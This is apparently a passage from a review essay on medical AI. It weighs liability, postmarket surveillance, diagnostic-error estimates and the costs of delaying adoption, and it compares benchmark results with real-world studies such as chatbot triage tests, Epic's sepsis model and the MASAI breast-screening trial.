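Aránguiz Dias and colleagues overstate when they conclude that fully autonomous systems do not exist in clinical settings. The FDA approved IDx's eye-screening software, which needs no clinician, in 2018, and Utah now has its prescribing pilots. Their interview participants came mostly from universities, research institutes and technology companies, and patients, hospital administrators and regulators were poorly represented. Even so, the interviews support Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that liability holds autonomy back.

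Liability does less to improve the software. According to the study, developers call their product a mere tool, hospitals point to the vendor's promises, and clinicians can be blamed both for following bad advice and for ignoring good advice. This leaves clinicians most exposed to lawsuits, even though they cannot fix the model.

The interviews also cast doubt on how well hospitals can sort tools by risk. The head of a health AI company warned of "terrible mistakes" if software wrote patients' histories directly into permanent records without human oversight, because over enough patients even rare errors would ruin lives. But Allen and colleagues place discharge summaries, a similar document, in their lowest risk category, with minimal human oversight. Software that drafts medical records is also among the AI tools that hospitals have adopted fastest.

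### Existential risk and present injustice

If the most likely harms are false records and biased advice, warnings about the end of civilisation may draw attention away from them. In *AI and the falling sky*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) make this case against focusing on existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential. They argue that such warnings get more weight than the evidence justifies because they make headlines. Many come from technology leaders who profit from AI and so have a conflict of interest when they lead the debate about its ethics.

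The harms of existing systems fall hardest on already disadvantaged people. Jecker and colleagues cite a preliminary study in which the language model GPT-4 gave different diagnoses and treatment recommendations depending on a patient's race or gender. They also object to considering AI's risks in isolation from other threats. Drug-resistant infections could threaten humanity too, and AI has helped researchers find two new antibiotics, so halting its development would also carry risks.

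Jecker and colleagues spend much of the article answering longtermists, who hold that improving the distant future is a key moral priority. The philosopher Ord argues that people not yet born vastly outnumber the living, so neglecting them favours a tiny minority. Jecker and colleagues reply that longtermists claim to speak for all humanity but come from a narrow part of it, and that many moral traditions start from duties to family and community. The philosopher MacAskill compares longtermists to the abolitionists, whom later generations thanked. Jecker and colleagues reply that abolitionists fought an injustice of their own time, and that people who never exist because humanity has died out are not wronged.

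Persson and Savulescu have suggested that biomedical treatment might one day make people less biased towards what is near in time and place. Jecker and colleagues argue that this suggestion takes for granted whose moral views need correcting. They also address the objection that a grave enough danger deserves attention even if its probability is uncertain. They respond that forecasts of AI-caused extinction have no past cases to draw on, and that people overrate the danger because the idea is dramatic.

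These replies are weaker when the feared catastrophe is in medicine. Its victims would be people alive today, often poor or ill, so caring about them does not require longtermism. The article also offers little evidence on whether talk of extinction diverts attention. It cites a poll of 1,600 scientists in which majorities worried about immediate problems such as entrenched bias and fraud, which suggests that headlines about extinction had not distracted them.

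Jecker and colleagues recommend taking existential risk seriously alongside present harms, and reducing it by an established method that defines risk as hazard × exposure × vulnerability. The Consent-GPT formula leaves out exposure. If a sepsis alarm has a fault, the hazard is the same in 300 hospitals as in one, but the exposure is 300 times as great. Vulnerability is lower wherever nurses can still recognise sepsis without the alarm.

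### Surveillance after sale

No hospital can detect that shared exposure on its own. The Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* proposes a way for hospitals to pool what they know. Paragon is a policy group, and its paper takes a position on regulation as well as on safety. Paragon calls the FDA's review before sale "still necessary" but opposes adding a second layer of testing, which it thinks would delay useful devices and raise costs. It wants new effort to go into monitoring devices after sale, and only those that are both capable of meaningful harm and unpredictable, meaning that they can give different outputs for the same input.

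Devices that keep learning after sale would periodically undergo the manufacturer's original tests again, less often if the results stayed stable. For devices with built-in randomness, such as many language models, hospitals' record systems would collect wrong outputs, safety events and signs of declining accuracy. Hospitals using the same device would combine their totals in a shared registry without exchanging patients' records. The registry would alert the manufacturer, the hospitals and, where appropriate, the FDA.

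Participation would be voluntary, but Paragon expects manufacturers to join because they fear lawsuits. A legal rule can protect a device maker when a doctor has judged the device suitable for the patient, but Paragon argues that the rule would not apply to software too opaque for a doctor to assess. The clinicians in the interview study expected to be blamed themselves.

Paragon prefers a registry to two rival plans. It argues that central testing laboratories could duplicate the FDA's work and give large technology companies too much influence. It also argues that most health systems cannot hire the specialists needed to run their own testing units, and that these units might have no way to share their findings.

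The registry resembles the pilot network in the preprint on AI as health infrastructure, although that preprint also recommended independent testing before use. The rest of Paragon's plan has gaps. Repeating old tests can reveal changes in the software, but not in the patients or the laboratory equipment unless hospitals add their own data, which the plan allows. The definition of unpredictability also fits poorly with the fear of correlated errors, because an alarm that always misses the same kind of patient, in every hospital, is predictable. Paragon's plan could leave such an alarm to ordinary safety reporting, where each missed case would again look like a late diagnosis.

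### What regulators and hospitals would have to do

All of these proposals depend on hospitals doing work that many are not equipped for. AHRQ advises them to define what counts as an AI-related safety event, set up a way to report and investigate such events, and give frontline staff a way to flag worrying outputs. A hospital can buy a tool without having any of this in place. Under the Consent-GPT procedure, the clinicians and managers who want a tool also classify its risk, and they avoid an ethics review and a trial if they call it standard use. The procedure works only if they are willing to say when a tool is not standard use.

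Regulators would need more power and more staff. Paragon Health Institute notes that the FDA can demand studies after sale only in limited circumstances and lacks the staff to evaluate every AI device within its authority. It also lists software that the agency does not review, including prediction tools that hospitals build themselves and algorithms that medical records companies supply to their customers. Since January 2026 the agency has asked to see less than before. Neither the decision procedure nor the registry would cover a chatbot that someone consults at home, because no hospital would classify its risk and usually no clinician would be there to report a mistake.

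Hospitals must also be able to stop using a tool once someone finds a fault, so they have to keep paying staff who can do the work without it, even if the software seems to make those staff unnecessary for years.

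## The case that waiting costs more lives than it saves

Trials, ethics reviews and shared registries take time, and patients keep dying of ordinary medical mistakes in the meantime. Suppose the sepsis alarm would save ten lives a year at one hospital. If the hospital studies it for three years before switching it on, thirty people die whom it would have saved, and their deaths are as hard to notice as deaths from a faulty alarm.

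People who want medical AI sooner argue that a hospital that withholds a better tool is responsible for the harm it would have prevented, and must justify the delay as carefully as it would justify using the tool. This argument holds only if present care does a great deal of harm and the new tool would do less. There is good evidence that present care does that much harm, but only an outcome trial can show whether a particular tool would reduce it. The argument is therefore strongest for tools that have already done well in randomised trials, as some AI tools for reading medical images have.

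### How many people diagnostic error harms

*Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA* (Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues, 2023) estimates that missed or delayed diagnoses kill or permanently disable about 795,000 Americans a year. This was the first national estimate to cover hospitals, emergency departments and clinics together.

Nobody counted these people one by one. The researchers started from 15 dangerous diseases: five disorders of the blood vessels and heart, five infections and five cancers. For each, they multiplied the number of Americans who get the disease in a year by the share whose diagnosis doctors miss or delay, and then by the share of those errors that end in death or permanent disability. For stroke, the sum looks like this:

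- 952,000 strokes × 17.5% missed or delayed = about 166,000 errors
- 166,000 errors × about 57% = about 94,000 people killed or permanently disabled

The researchers estimated that diagnostic error seriously harmed 795,000 people, of whom 371,000 died and 424,000 were disabled. The plausible range was 598,000 to just over a million. They first estimated that 403,000 people were harmed across the 15 diseases. They then added the other vascular diseases, infections and cancers, using error rates from the first 15, which raised the total to 603,000. In earlier clinical studies, these three groups accounted for 75.8% of serious harm from diagnostic error, so the researchers divided 603,000 by 0.758 to cover all diseases. The disease counts date from 2012 to 2014.

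The share of errors that do serious harm is the least certain number in this calculation. Marang-van de Mheen, Thomas and Graber (2023), in *How safe is the diagnostic process in healthcare?*, an editorial in the same journal, trace it to five studies with 1,216 errors, of which 374, or 30.8%, led to death or permanent disability. Newman-Toker and colleagues used that percentage for every disease, adjusting it for severity. But two of the five studies had asked doctors to recall errors, and they probably recalled the ones that ended badly. Two more had selected records with warning signs of harm. Only the fifth, which relied on voluntary reports, is likely to have produced too low a percentage.

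*Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* reviewed hospital records directly and found a lower share. Of 347 patients, 52 had a diagnostic error, and five of those 52 (about 10%) suffered major harm. Five cases are too few for a precise figure, and a general ward has many patients whose illnesses are less dangerous than stroke or sepsis.

In their editorial, Marang-van de Mheen and colleagues also think the main estimate counts too many cases, because it includes illnesses that hospitals recorded as secondary diagnoses. They think the lower total of 549,000, which Newman-Toker and colleagues got by counting only principal diagnoses, is probably closer to the truth. They also prefer to say that errors "contributed to" the harm. Some people whose lung cancer a doctor misses would have died of it anyway, and the studies had no control group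 to show how many.

Emergency doctors have criticized one of the estimate's sources, a 2022 review for AHRQ that supplied error rates for five of the diseases. ACEP Now's *An incorrect report on emergency department diagnostic errors* (2023) reports that all the major emergency medicine societies signed a protest against the review, whose national total was based on three small studies with a combined 1,758 patients. The objection applies less to the five error rates, which came from pooled studies of each disease.

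Half a million is therefore a safer figure to use than 795,000, and it is still very large. Newman-Toker and colleagues calculate that halving the errors in the 15 diseases could spare about 200,000 people a year. At the same rate, a tool that prevented only a tenth of those errors would spare about 40,000, or about 28,000 if the total is half a million, and that many people would lose their lives or health with each year of delay. However, the estimate leaves out everyone harmed by false alarms and by treatment for diseases they do not have. A tool that caught more strokes by sending many more healthy people for scans would reduce the 795,000 but add to this other harm.

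### Charlotte Blease's case for AI doctors

Some doctors expect AI to assist their profession. In *‘We Can’t Afford All These Humans’*, Walker and Gorenstein (2026) interviewed one of them, the physician and writer Bob Wachter, who is cautiously optimistic that AI will bring a "golden age" of medicine. Blease (2025) goes further in *Dr Bot* and asks whether patients need human doctors for much of what doctors now do.

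Blease, a philosopher and health researcher at Uppsala University, argues in Next Big Idea Club's *The A.I. Will See You Now* that doctors get tired and distracted and cannot keep up with research. A new biomedical article appears every 39 seconds, so skimming the summaries of 2% of them would take more than 22 hours a day. Software does not tire, and patients often tell a machine things they would be embarrassed to tell a doctor.

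Blease accepts that chatbots make mistakes and can be biased. But doctors are biased too, and Blease thinks software will be easier to correct. In one study of knee X-rays, an AI model's readings accounted for 43% of the differences in arthritis pain between groups of different race, income and education, while radiologists' readings accounted for 9%. Blease argues that critics should ask whether machines make more mistakes than people, instead of listing only the machines' mistakes.

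That is the right comparison, but some of Blease's evidence is thin. A chatbot that identified 90% of rare diseases "within eight suggestions" was tested on ten such cases, so it got nine, and someone would still have to choose among the eight suggestions. Blease also attributes more than 250,000 American deaths a year to medical error, about a third of them to misdiagnosis. Newman-Toker and colleagues give the range of earlier estimates as 12,500 to 250,000, and The Conversation's *Deadly medical errors are less common than headlines suggest* describes research that found far fewer deaths than the highest claims. A third of 250,000 is about 83,000 deaths from misdiagnosis, less than a quarter of Newman-Toker's 371,000, so people who cite both figures are relying on incompatible counts.

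Doctors who reviewed Blease's book disagreed about it. In *Book review*, Lehman (2025), a retired general practitioner, agreed that a doctor's job requires more than any human can do and welcomed AI's help. In *Will AI replace doctors?*, Halloran (2025), a general practitioner in Melbourne, objected that Blease blames doctors for the failures of health systems but does not discuss the gaps in American insurance or the years-long waits for hospital appointments in Britain. Halloran added that patients need physical examinations, surgery and anaesthesia, which chatbots do not provide.

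A doctor reviewing Blease's book in the New Statesman (2025) recalled finding a missing surgical needle partly because they had noticed how furiously a nurse opened the packet, a detail no software would have recorded. The doctor expected Blease to dismiss the story as "anecdata". This one case shows that doctors use information that software lacks, but it cannot show whether doctors or software make fewer mistakes overall.

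### Where doctors are scarce

Comparing AI with human doctors matters less for people who cannot see a doctor. The World Health Organization's (WHO) *Health workforce strategy & global governance processes* projects a worldwide shortage of 11 million health workers by 2030, up from an earlier projection of 10 million. In *Expanding access to health care through AI* (KT Press, 2026), Bill Gates writes that Rwanda has one health worker per 1,000 people, while the WHO recommends about four. At the current pace, closing that gap would take 180 years. Gates also cites a WHO estimate that poor-quality care contributes to 6 to 8 million deaths a year in low- and middle-income countries.

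Fortune (2026) reports that Bill Gates sees AI as a "game changer" for expanding access to good care. In January 2026, the Gates Foundation and OpenAI committed $50 million in funding, technology and support to bring AI to 1,000 African primary care clinics by 2028, beginning in Rwanda. OpenAI's announcement, *Horizon 1000* (2026), puts the shortage of health workers in sub-Saharan Africa alone at about 5.6 million.

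Vota (2025), who works on technology for development, argues in *When Does NOT Using AI in LMIC Healthcare Become Unethical?* that withholding generative AI from poorer countries will soon be as indefensible as denying any other life-saving treatment. Vota writes that in many places the choice is between AI-assisted care and "no care at all".

Often, though, people already have some access to care. allAfrica describes tens of thousands of community health workers who serve every village in Rwanda, and health insurance that has reached millions of people. Whether a chatbot helps then depends on who uses it and what they would have done otherwise. Suppose 1,000 people fall seriously ill and 900 of them can reach a clinic. The clinic recognises 80% of serious illnesses and a chatbot recognises 70%. The clinic alone identifies 720 cases. If all 1,000 people use the chatbot instead, it identifies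 700. If the 900 still go to the clinic and only the other 100 use the chatbot, the total is 790.

Horizon 1000 largely avoids this problem because it aims to help clinic staff follow complex guidelines and spend less time on paperwork. Vota also wants health workers to stay involved. Their arguments support giving a nurse better advice more than they support a phone app that keeps a sick person from going to the clinic.

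### When treatment is the bottleneck

A correct diagnosis won't save a patient if the clinic lacks the medicine to treat them. In *Dr Bot*, Blease asks what accurate AI is worth to patients who lack electricity or the drugs they need. The Gates Foundation likewise acknowledges in *The road to 2045* that a new treatment will not save lives if health workers lack the supplies or training to deliver it. Such shortages presumably cause some of the 6 to 8 million deaths that Gates cites, so better advice could prevent only some of those deaths.

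Richer countries have bottlenecks too. Ranji's *AI might get you a quicker diagnosis* describes a 2026 study of a large trial in Britain's National Health Service of a blood test for many kinds of cancer. Researchers at RAND, a research institute, compared the eight regions in the trial with 13 that were not. In the first year, patients with suspected cancer were more likely to get a late diagnosis in the trial regions. Anyone whose blood test suggested cancer still needed a scan, a specialist and perhaps a biopsy, and joined the same queue as everyone else.

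The blood test did not use AI, and the comparison was observational, so something else may have slowed those regions down. Ranji, a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, who uses AI in practice, has no proof yet that AI leads doctors to order more tests. But if it does, it could harm patients who never used the tool. A trial that followed only the tool's users would miss that harm. The RAND researchers found the delays only because 13 regions had gone without the test.

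### When not using AI becomes a legal risk

Doctors may have to adopt AI before its safety is established, because avoiding it could expose them to lawsuits. Pickett, Woodrow and Robson (2025) raise this possibility in *Are we at the point where not using AI in medicine poses risk?*, written on behalf of Avant, an Australian company that insures doctors against malpractice claims. They suggest the profession will have to identify when AI becomes an accepted tool for a given condition, and they expect this to happen first in radiology and dermatology. After that, a doctor who refuses to use AI could be putting patients at risk.

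Pickett and colleagues do not say that medicine has reached this point. They tell doctors to demand evidence, run pilots and check the software's output, and they see no prospect of AI replacing clinicians. The article discloses that Avant, an insurer, also sells an AI scribe, so it has a commercial interest in adoption as well as an interest in avoiding claims.

*Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) examines whether doctors could be negligent under English law for not using AI. Since the *Bolam* case of 1957, doctors have not been negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts. This protects a doctor who works without AI as long as respectable colleagues do the same. In *Bolitho*, in 1997, the House of Lords added that the accepted practice must be logical. A court could therefore decide that the whole profession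 was wrong to ignore a better technology. Judges have already questioned doctors' failure to use available diagnostic tests where a small chance of serious harm made that failure hard to defend.

Froomkin and colleagues, whom Berz quotes, predicted in 2019 that malpractice law would require machines in some areas of diagnosis once they were demonstrably better than doctors. Berz argues that better statistics are not enough, and that a duty to use a tool should arise only when a responsible institution has endorsed it and doctors have enough information to judge when to rely on it. Doctors would need to know before adoption how the tool works and where it fails, and afterwards they would need help interpreting each result.

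One of Berz's reasons is that a better average can hide harm to a minority. For example, software could raise the share of correct diagnoses from 80% to 90% for nine patients in ten but lower it to 50% for the tenth. Overall accuracy would rise to 86%, and a law based only on the average would require doctors to use the software even on the patients it harms.

Juries may blame doctors for missing what an AI found before legal theory settles whether they should. Vota describes an experiment in which people were 23% more likely to hold a radiologist legally liable for missing an abnormality if an AI system had found it. A doctor who expects such a verdict has a reason to follow the software even when it seems wrong, which would strengthen automation bias. Legal pressure could also make clinical trials harder to run. Once lawyers regard a tool as part of proper care, a hospital that withholds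 it from half its patients to measure its effect may fear that those patients will sue.

### Comparing a rollout with a trial

The cost of waiting depends on what a health system can learn and undo later. Suppose a new tool has an 80% chance of saving 1,000 lives a year if every hospital uses it, and a 20% chance of costing 2,000. On average, a year of full use saves 0.8 × 1,000 − 0.2 × 2,000 = 400 lives. Over five years, a government could choose among these plans:

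| Plan | If the tool works | If the tool harms | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full rollout that nobody can undo | 5,000 saved | 10,000 lost | 2,000 |
| One-year trial on a tenth of patients, then the correct decision | 4,100 saved | 200 lost | 3,240 |
| Full rollout, with any harm found and stopped after one year | 5,000 saved | 2,000 lost | 3,600 |

The irreversible rollout saves an expected 400 lives in each of five years. The trial saves a tenth of that, or 40, in its first year, but then avoids the harmful outcome entirely. Its 80% chance of saving 1,000 lives in each of the remaining four years adds an expected 3,200. The reversible rollout saves the same 3,200, plus 400 in the first year.

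So the case for immediate use is good if someone finds the harm quickly and hospitals can still work without the tool. Each extra year a harmful tool stays in use lowers the expected total by 400 lives, and the rollout does worse than the trial if finding and stopping the harm takes more than about 23 months. Hospitals that have let their experienced staff go may be unable to stop using the tool even after someone finds the fault, and their results would then be closer to the first row of the table.

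If the trial takes three years instead of one, the expected total falls to 1,720, less than the irreversible rollout achieves. Such a delay is plausible, since detecting a modest fall in sepsis deaths could take 240,000 admissions. People who object to waiting are right about trials that recruit a few hospitals at a time and produce results only after the product has changed.

In an expected total, many small benefits can also offset a rare disaster. A tool with a 99% chance of saving 1,000 lives a year and a 1% chance of causing 50,000 deaths saves 490 lives a year on average, more than the 400 in the example. A government could still reasonably refuse it, because 50,000 deaths in a year might also overwhelm hospitals and destroy trust in them. A successful trial of the original version would not reveal a danger introduced by a later software update.

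The third plan also assumes that someone notices the harm within a year, but a full rollout leaves no hospitals without the tool to serve as a control group. Analysts could compare deaths before and after the rollout, but a bad winter or a change in staffing could hide 2,000 deaths spread across a country.

A health system could keep a comparison group while still giving most patients the tool. If it gave the tool to a randomly chosen nine-tenths of hospitals and made the correct decision after one year, the expected total would be 360 + 3,200 = 3,560 lives, only 40 fewer than the full rollout with harm found in a year. But if the tool turned out to be harmful, 1,800 people would die in that year, compared with 200 in the small trial.

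## Do good test results predict safe care?

When a government is choosing between a rollout and a trial, the only figures on whether the tool works usually come from tests. Researchers have now studied several kinds of medical AI both in tests and in use, so we can compare the two. Most of the language models in these studies are six months to two and a half years older than the best models of late 2026, so some of the failures are probably out of date. Others came from how people used the models, and a better model may not fix those.

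### Beating doctors on paper

In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Science, April 2026), Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues compared doctors with a model from OpenAI's o1 series, first released in September 2024. Much of the study used complex written cases, which researchers have treated as the standard test for medical computer systems for more than 65 years. The most realistic part used 76 cases from an emergency department. Reviewers who did not know the source of each answer compared the model's lists of possible diagnoses with those of attending physicians, the senior doctors in charge of patients.

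The model matched or outperformed the physicians at every stage, according to a summary by epocrates, a reference service for doctors. Its lead was largest at triage, when staff first sort patients by urgency and know least about them. At that stage, the model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67.1% of cases (51 patients), compared with 50.0% to 55.3% for the physicians (at most 42 patients). With so few cases, luck could explain much of the nine-patient gap, but not the consistent results across the rest of the study.

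Brodeur and colleagues had titled an earlier version *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), but dropped "superhuman" before *Science* published the study. It tested only reasoning from text, and nobody treated a patient on the model's advice. Because newer models would probably score higher on the same cases, the study is good evidence that AI can reason about a written case as well as a doctor. It doesn't show what happens when someone has to supply the facts and act on the answer, and the researchers call for trials in live care.

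### Scoring advice by the harm it could do

A consultation involves more than diagnosis. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark to measure how often an AI's advice could injure a patient if a doctor followed it exactly. They drew 100 cases in ten specialties from real electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist for advice, and changed details to protect the patients' privacy. They also wrote ten variants of each case with changes that should not affect the advice.

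For every case the researchers drew up a long list of things a doctor might do, good and bad, such as ordering a urine test or starting a particular antibiotic. Three doctors, at least two of them specialists, rated each action from 1 to 9:

- At 7 or above, a doctor should take the action, and leaving it out is an error of omission.
- At 3 or below, a doctor should not take it, and recommending it is an error of commission.
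- Ratings between these count as uncertain, and neither choice is a harmful error.

An error is severe if the action's rating is 1 or 9 and all three doctors agreed on that severity. A language model then compared each plan with the list. Its verdicts matched those of doctors about as often as doctors' verdicts matched each other.

In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced skin cancer had reacted violently to an infusion of nivolumab, a drug that helps the immune system attack tumours. Her doctor asked whether she could have the next dose. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling it and sending her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, advised giving it more slowly with protective drugs, although the guidance is to stop after a reaction that serious.

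Wu and colleagues focused on 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical literature before answering. Each system made potentially severe errors in between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases, and the clinical tools had the lowest rates. More than 80% of severe errors were omissions. Every model also did worse on variants of the cases with irrelevant details added, so such details in a patient's record could change a model's advice.

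The researchers also scored an imaginary doctor who does nothing. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than any model's, which supports the argument that withholding advice can injure people too. But this is a very easy standard to beat, because every case came from a doctor who had already seen a reason to ask for help. Doing nothing can only produce omissions, so only 37 in 100 cases contained a step that all three raters thought it severely harmful to skip. If about four fifths of the worst model's error cases were omissions, it missed such a step in roughly 20 of those 37 cases. The best system made severe errors of any kind in only about 3 in 100 cases.

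A more useful comparison is with doctors doing their ordinary work. In a randomised study, 101 American generalists each wrote plans for six of the cases, two with conventional references, two with GPT-5.4 in a chat window, and two with any resource they liked. The researchers combined completeness and correctness into one score, weighting severe errors 24 times and moderate errors eight times as heavily as mild ones. Suppose a case calls for one severe, one moderate and two mild actions, ranked by importance, for a total weight of 24 + 8 + 1 + 1 = 34. A plan that misses only the two mild actions covers 32 of the 34 points, or 94%, while one that misses only the severe action covers 29%.

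Access to AI raised the doctors' scores modestly, but they still scored below many AI systems working alone. When the doctors used the assistant, they exchanged an average of only 1.8 rounds of messages with it, and they often left its good suggestions out of their plans. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own, they would have scored higher than either they or the assistant did.

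The AI models' lead over doctors may come partly from more thorough writing. The grader often marked an action as missing when a plan only implied it, and doctors may not write down all the advice they would give in person. Wu and colleagues also caution that their percentages are not rates of injury in real care. Still, GPT-5.4 was the strongest model under the study's instructions in April 2026, and doctors will still sometimes fail to use good advice even as the advice improves.

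### When the patient does the asking

The gap between what a model could do and what its users achieved was even wider among the public. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people written scenarios of illness from a set of ten and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. They randomly assigned people to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use any source.

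When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%, which was no better than the control group.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to find out why. They found that participants often gave incomplete or wrong information and that the models sometimes gave misleading answers (Nature Asia, 2026). Small differences in wording could matter a great deal. In an example from Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, a volunteer reported a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested a possible migraine and rest in a dark room. The scenario described bleeding around the brain, and following that advice could be fatal.

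The volunteers were healthy people reading about an imagined illness, and someone in real pain might describe it better or worse. All three models date from 2024. Newer ones may ask better questions, but more medical knowledge alone would help little, since these models already recognised nearly every condition when given all the facts. The study also found that conversations between a chatbot and a simulated patient did not predict how real people would fare, which weakens the case for using simulated patients in place of human volunteers.

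OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it that month on 60 written cases, each under 16 sets of conditions, which produced 960 answers. According to the study's log, it ran on gpt-5-mini, a small model from 2025. For each case it had to recommend monitoring at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to an emergency department at once.

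The finding that made the news was that ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than the patient needed in 52% of emergencies. That figure is 33 of 64 answers about only two illnesses, worsening asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate set of unmistakable emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, ChatGPT Health made no errors in 128 answers. It also recommended seeing a doctor or going to hospital for 65% of people who could safely have stayed at home.

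Other results depend less on those two illnesses. In borderline cases, a remark that played down the symptoms increased the share of shifted answers from 3% to 13%. For a patient who had thoughts of suicide and had identified a method, ChatGPT Health displayed a crisis message in all 16 conversations that described only the symptoms, but in none of the 16 that also included test results and vital signs. Race and gender had no statistically clear effect.

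An OpenAI spokesperson, quoted in Word & Brown's *ChatGPT Health ‘Under-Triaged’ Half Of Medical Emergencies In A New Study*, objected that people normally answer the chatbot's follow-up questions instead of relying on one reply. The test had forbidden such questions and demanded a single letter as the verdict. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, examined how much this mattered. They ran the published cases through six leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and varied the wording of the case and the form of the answer. On the same two emergencies, the error rate moved a long way:

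| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter, as in the first test | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| As a patient might write it | Free text | 50% |
| As a patient might write it | One letter | 21% |

Every free-text answer that counted as an error still told the patient to see a doctor within a day or two, and many said to go to an emergency department if a home test came back high. Across all 60 cases, 60% of the free-text answers made the decision depend on something the patient had yet to check or report. A doctor who reviewed a sample of the answers thought most were safe, and disagreed that the asthma patient had to go to an emergency department immediately. Fraile Navarro and colleagues had argued in an earlier version that natural conversation restores the models' performance, but they withdrew that claim when the new experiment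 suggested the opposite.

Their critique shows that 52% is not a reliable estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies. It does not show that ChatGPT Health performs better than the original test found, because they could not test it. When the asthma case included test results and the answer had to be one letter, the six models chose the emergency department in all 12 runs, while ChatGPT Health had done so in 3 of 16. The original test also varied the patient's race, gender and circumstances, so the conditions were not identical, but the format alone is unlikely to explain so large a difference. ChatGPT Health may have been weaker than the best models available at the time.

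Not all products err in the same direction. *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenEvidence, a chatbot many American doctors use, leaned towards caution. That is safer for the individual patient, but needless referrals lengthen the wait for everyone else.

### An alarm in hundreds of hospitals

Hospitals have used Epic's sepsis model since 2018. Hundreds had installed it by 2021, when University of Michigan researchers found that it detected only 33% of sepsis cases at their hospital.

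Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can retrain on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated this version at four American health systems, using live data from 227,091 hospital and emergency visits. The main measure was the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The new version scored between 0.82 and 0.92, close to Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86, and beat the old version at every site.

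That is a real improvement, but AUROC doesn't measure how many alerts nurses must respond to. To compare the sites, Wong and colleagues set each alarm to catch 60% of sepsis cases. Between 13% and 26% of flagged patients then developed sepsis, up from 7% to 14% with the old version. The score threshold required ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's threshold could miss many patients or overwhelm its staff with alerts. If each alert is counted separately, and is correct only when sepsis follows within 12 hours, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each correct one.

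The figures also leave out some of the sickest patients. The model is unreliable in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded people who met the definition of sepsis by the end of that hour and had no blood count result. At Michigan, this removed 30% of all sepsis cases.

A model can also get a high AUROC because many of the patients are easy to classify. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version silently on 198,494 visits to the hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts. The model scored 0.89 under the definition of sepsis it was trained on. But 68% of the visits were by people the emergency department sent home, few of whom had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, for whom the warning matters most, the score was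 0.75. It was also 0.75 when the researchers counted only predictions made before a doctor had ordered a lactate test, an early sign that the doctor suspected sepsis. Two other standard definitions of sepsis gave overall scores of 0.85 and 0.94, so a vendor could report a higher or lower score for the same software by choosing a different definition.

Later in 2026, *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled outside tests of several Epic tools. According to Vaidya, Epic responded that most of those studies had examined first-generation models, and that the four-site study had since validated the current sepsis model. The first point is fair, but in August 2025 more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original version, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new one. The four-site study validated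 only the model's predictions, and Wong and colleagues state that they did not design it to measure effects on outcomes such as deaths.

A more accurate alarm might save lives, or its extra warnings might only reach doctors who had already begun treatment. Tarabichi, who took part in the four-site study, had earlier led a randomised trial of a sepsis warning in an emergency department. Patients got antibiotics sooner when doctors and pharmacists saw the warning. That makes a benefit plausible, especially where staff have a clear routine for responding, but the trial doesn't show how the second version affects patients across 731 hospitals.

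### Trials that followed patients

The evidence for AI in breast screening is much better. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read the mammograms with low scores, and two read those with high scores. This cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

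The final results, which The Lancet published in January 2026, included the number of interval cancers. These are cancers found between screenings, often because the earlier screening missed them, and they tend to be more dangerous. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, or about 82 women against 93. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the researchers had set out to show that AI was not appreciably worse, and they did. Screening with AI also found a larger share of the cancers, 81% against 74%, with almost no increase in false alarms.

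The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, which would take many more years. Some of the additional cancers detected might never have harmed anyone. The trial also took place in one country's screening programme, with experienced radiologists. Even so, it tested the software in live care on the exact job it does, and the software performed well, as the laboratory results had suggested it would. One reason may be that the software receives the same kind of image in testing and in use, and the user does not have to decide what to tell it.

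A language model that advises clinicians depends on many more people to affect a patient's care. Penda Health, which runs clinics around Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult that checks a clinician's notes during the visit and warns of possible mistakes. It ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Most of the clinicians were clinical officers, who see patients on their own after a three-year diploma.

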